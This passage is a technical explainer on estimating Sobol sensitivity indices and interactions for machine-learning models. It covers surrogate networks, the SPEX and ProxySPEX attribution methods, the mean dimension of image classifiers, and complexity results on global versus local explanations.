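That check also limits how misleading a surrogate can be. If a surrogate explains a share R² of the variance, any input it ignores entirely must have a true total index of at most 1 − R². Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to imitate Level E, a simulator that predicts the radiation dose from a nuclear waste site. The network explained 97.4% of the variance. Its total indices were 0.66 for the flow rate of a stream and 0.63 for the speed of water through the first layer of rock. These large indices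 are trustworthy, and they agree with earlier results from the simulator itself. But five of the 12 inputs had estimated indices of 0.03 or less, about the same as the share of variance the network left unexplained (0.026).

Hahn and colleagues trained this surrogate on 50,000 simulator results, while the standard procedure with N = 1,000 needs only 14,000. The surrogate made sense because those results already existed, but it would have been a poor way to save runs otherwise. A surrogate for a model with 150,528 inputs can learn from a few thousand runs only under strong assumptions, such as that most inputs don't matter or that few of them interact.

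Existing data can sometimes replace new runs. Suppose the bank has stored last year's applications with their scores. To estimate the first-order index of income, it can sort applicants into narrow income bands, average the scores in each band, and divide the variance of these averages by the variance of all the scores. Estimating the total index requires comparing inputs that differ in only one feature, and stored data rarely contain such pairs. For the running function, the bank would get the first-order indices (0.25, 0, 0) but no total indices.

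Hahn and colleagues instead take one record from an existing dataset, replace a single feature with its value from another random record, and rerun the model. Jansen's formula then turns the changes in output into total indices. The ranges and probabilities come from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to specify them. The procedure still takes a new run for every feature of every record. Replacing one feature at a time also breaks the dependence between features, so when features are correlated, the procedure estimates a variant of the total index. This variant is still zero exactly when a feature has no effect on the model, a property the usual total index can lose when inputs are correlated.

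### Assuming that few interactions matter

A prompt with 100 words has about 79 million possible combinations of up to five words. If each had an important effect on the answer, no practical number of runs could find them all. SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, builds on evidence that only a few combinations have strong effects and that these usually involve few words. In one of their examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give positive credit to "never" and to "fails", but SPEX attributes the positive effect to the two together.

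SPEX masks parts of one input and writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of parts. Let s be 1 for a part that stays and −1 for a part that the mask removes. For the running function at (1, 1, 1), with 0 replacing whatever the mask removes, the sum is

f = 1.25 + 0.5·s1 + 0.75·s2 + 0.75·s3 + 0.75·s2·s3.

Five of the eight possible terms are present here, but with hundreds of words, SPEX relies on nearly all the terms being close to zero. It chooses the masks in a pattern that sorts the coefficients into 256 bins and sums each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one of them. SPEX then shifts the masks in known ways, which flips the sign of a coefficient according to the words it involves. The pattern of signs identifies those words, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. Binning the coefficients in three different ways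 helps separate large ones that share a bin.

With the settings in the paper, the number of runs is roughly

3 · 2⁸ · 5 · log(n),

where n is the number of words or other parts, the 3 is the number of binnings, and the 5 sets roughly how many words an interaction can contain. For 100 words this comes to about 20,000 runs. Because of the logarithm, 1,000 words need only about one and a half times as many. This assumes that the number of strong interactions stays the same, since otherwise SPEX would need more bins. In tests on film reviews and reading questions, it reproduced the model's responses to random masks up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions.

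Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that if several words have a strong joint effect, smaller sets of the same words usually do too. When they removed one word from each of the strongest interactions in two tasks, more than 80% of the smaller sets were also among the strongest. ProxySPEX therefore uses boosted decision trees, which build up interactions one split at a time. It trains the trees to imitate the language model's responses to random masks, then reads the interactions off them. The trees are a surrogate for the model's behaviour around a single input. Running time fell by less than the number of runs, about threefold for a small language model and fivefold for a model that matches images with captions.

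The running function satisfies this assumption in the formula above, where s2 and s3 have their own terms as well as a joint one. But replacing removed inputs with −1 instead of 0 changes the formula to s1 + 3·s2·s3. The strongest interaction is now between two inputs that have no terms of their own, so a first split on x2 or x3 would not improve a tree's predictions. With three inputs the trees would probably find the interaction anyway, but among hundreds of words they could easily miss it. SPEX does not require the smaller sets to matter, so it is safer in such cases.

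Both papers judge an explanation by how well it predicts the model's response to random masks, which remove about half of the words. What matters in half-deleted text may differ from what matters when one word changes, as Fel and colleagues showed with film reviews.

Both methods also explain only one input at a time. If ProxySPEX needs about 2,000 runs for a prompt of 100 words, then 1,000 such prompts need 2 million. The standard Sobol procedure, treating each of the 100 positions as an input, would take 102,000 runs. However, it would measure each position's influence across all prompts instead of explaining each prompt, and it is unclear what the 37th word means across all prompts, just as it is unclear what a given pixel means across all photographs.

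### How many inputs interact at once

The *mean dimension* of a model summarises whether its inputs act mostly alone, in pairs or in larger groups. It is the average number of inputs in a term of Hoeffding's decomposition, with each term weighted by its share of the variance:

mean dimension = Σ (number of inputs in the term) · (variance of the term) / Var(f).

In the running example, a single input accounts for 25% of the variance and a pair of inputs for 75%, so the mean dimension is 1 · 0.25 + 2 · 0.75 = 1.75. The mean dimension always equals the sum of the total indices, and ranges from 1 for a purely additive function to the number of inputs.

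Hoyt and Owen compared three ways to estimate it. The simplest uses a fresh pair of runs for each of Nd comparisons, which takes 2Nd runs. Comparing N starting points with d changed versions of each takes N(d + 1). The third scheme, *winding stairs*, takes Nd + 1 and resembles a Morris walk that returns to the first input after changing the last. Reusing runs can make the estimate less accurate, because one unusually large output then affects many comparisons and the errors add up instead of cancelling. For some functions, this outweighs the saving in runs. On the neural network they studied, winding stairs was the most efficient scheme.

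That network classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels. It calculates a score for each digit, and a final step called *softmax* turns the ten scores into probabilities. Hoyt and Owen drew every pixel independently from 13 different distributions, ranging from random black and white to the values that each pixel takes in real images of a given digit. The mean dimensions of the scores were between 1.35 and 1.92. After softmax, most were between 3 and 20, and one reached 36. Softmax raises the mean dimension because it exponentiates the scores, which turns sums into products. Two estimates for the probability of a "1" exceeded 900, although the maximum is 784. That probability hardly varied under those two distributions, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero.

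The network predicts the same digit from its scores as from its probabilities, but the scores involve far fewer interactions. An analyst who can choose which output to explain should therefore consider the scores.

A low mean dimension guarantees that simple effects account for much of the variance. If the mean dimension is D, single inputs account for at least a fraction 2 − D of the variance, since every other term contains two or more inputs. Terms with three or more inputs account for at most (D − 1)/2. For the digit scores, single pixels and pairs together therefore account for at least 54% of the variance when D is 1.92 and at least 82% when D is 1.35. Interactions among 100 or more pixels account for at most about 1%. This helps surrogates and sparse methods, which work best when they can leave out interactions among many inputs. A low mean dimension also makes one-at-a-time analysis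 less likely to mislead, although such an analysis still failed badly on the running function, where D = 1.75.

Estimating the mean dimension could take fairly little computation. It requires only the sum of the total indices, so an analyst can test a random sample of pixels and scale up the result. The estimate will be poor if a few pixels dominate and the sample misses them. The mean dimension does not identify which inputs interact, and 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs. It also does not reduce the computation needed to estimate a total index for every pixel.

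All 13 distributions draw the pixels independently, and the resulting images look like noise or smudges. The similar results could therefore share the same error. Hahn and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by converting photographs into components that are uncorrelated with one another, and changing those instead of pixels. They measured the interactions in the negative log probability of the correct class, for networks trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object:

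| Network | Mean dimension | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.2 |

The deeper networks had higher mean dimensions and made fewer errors. Within the ResNet family, the mean dimension rose from 6.14 with 18 layers to 7.65 with 50, and then stayed at about 8 up to 152 layers. These values are far below 3,072, the number of values in each photograph. But the guarantees above give no information about single inputs or pairs once the mean dimension exceeds 3, so the reassuring result for digits does not apply to these networks.

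The values are also inexact, because the definition assumes full independence and uncorrelated components can still depend on one another. In a separate layer-by-layer analysis of LeNet-5, some of the averages were as low as 0.79, although a true mean dimension cannot be less than 1. The remaining dependence is a likely reason. Hahn and colleagues acknowledge that the components are not strictly independent and use the measure mainly to compare networks.

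### Why an easier global problem does not make Sobol indices cheap

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that one kind of explanation of a neural network is easier to find globally than locally. They study networks that make yes-or-no decisions from yes-or-no features. A set of features is *sufficient* for one input if fixing those features guarantees the decision, whatever values the others take. It is globally sufficient if this holds for every input. The task is to find the smallest sufficient set.

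Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a high income or large savings. For an applicant with both, either feature alone is sufficient for approval. Globally, the only minimal sufficient set contains both features, because the decision depends on income for some applicants and on savings for others.

The number of minimal sufficient sets for a single input can grow exponentially with the number of features, and finding the smallest may mean searching through them. By contrast, there is only one minimal global set, which contains exactly the features that can each change the decision on their own for at least one input. One can therefore find it by starting with all the features, testing them one by one in any order, and removing each one that is not needed.

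The table shows how hard each task is for three kinds of model. "Polynomial" means that an efficient algorithm exists. The other entries are classes of problems that researchers believe have no efficient algorithm, and they get harder from NP and coNP to Σ₂ and then #P.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set, one input | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
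| Smallest sufficient set, global | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Share of cases with the same decision, one input | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| Share of cases with the same decision, global | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

For neural networks, the global version of the first task is easier than the local version, but still hard. Testing a feature means proving that it doesn't change the decision for any input. Bassan and colleagues suggest using software that verifies properties of neural networks, with one call per feature. A loan model with 20 features would need 20 calls, and in the worst case each could take impractically long. For linear models, the local version is easy and the global version is harder.

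A minimal global set also contains much less information than a list of Sobol indices. If all combinations of features are possible, the set contains exactly the features whose total Sobol index for the decision is above zero, so it includes a feature that changes one decision in a billion as well as one that changes half of them. A Sobol index measures how much a feature matters, which requires counting or averaging over all the inputs, as in the last two rows of the table. In those rows, the global version is no easier than the local one.

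A small construction makes the connection exact. Take any network g that approves a share q of all inputs. Add a new yes-or-no feature that works as a switch, so that the combined model approves only if the switch is on and g approves. If every feature is equally likely to be yes or no, the total index of the switch is

T = 1 / (2 − q).

Knowing T exactly is enough to calculate q and so count the inputs that g approves. Counting these inputs is #P-complete for neural networks, and an exact method for total indices that was fast on every network would also do this counting quickly.

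These theorems concern exact answers in the worst case, but in practice analysts estimate Sobol indices by sampling. The theorems therefore do not change the number of runs needed. The loan model still needs 22,000, because sampling error depends on N and on how the output varies, not on how hard an exact calculation would be. The image classifier still needs 150.5 million, because every input requires a separate comparison. However, sampling cannot prove that an index is zero. If a feature changes one decision in a million, 22,000 runs will most likely show no effect, so a bank that needs certainty about a protected feature would have to use verification instead.
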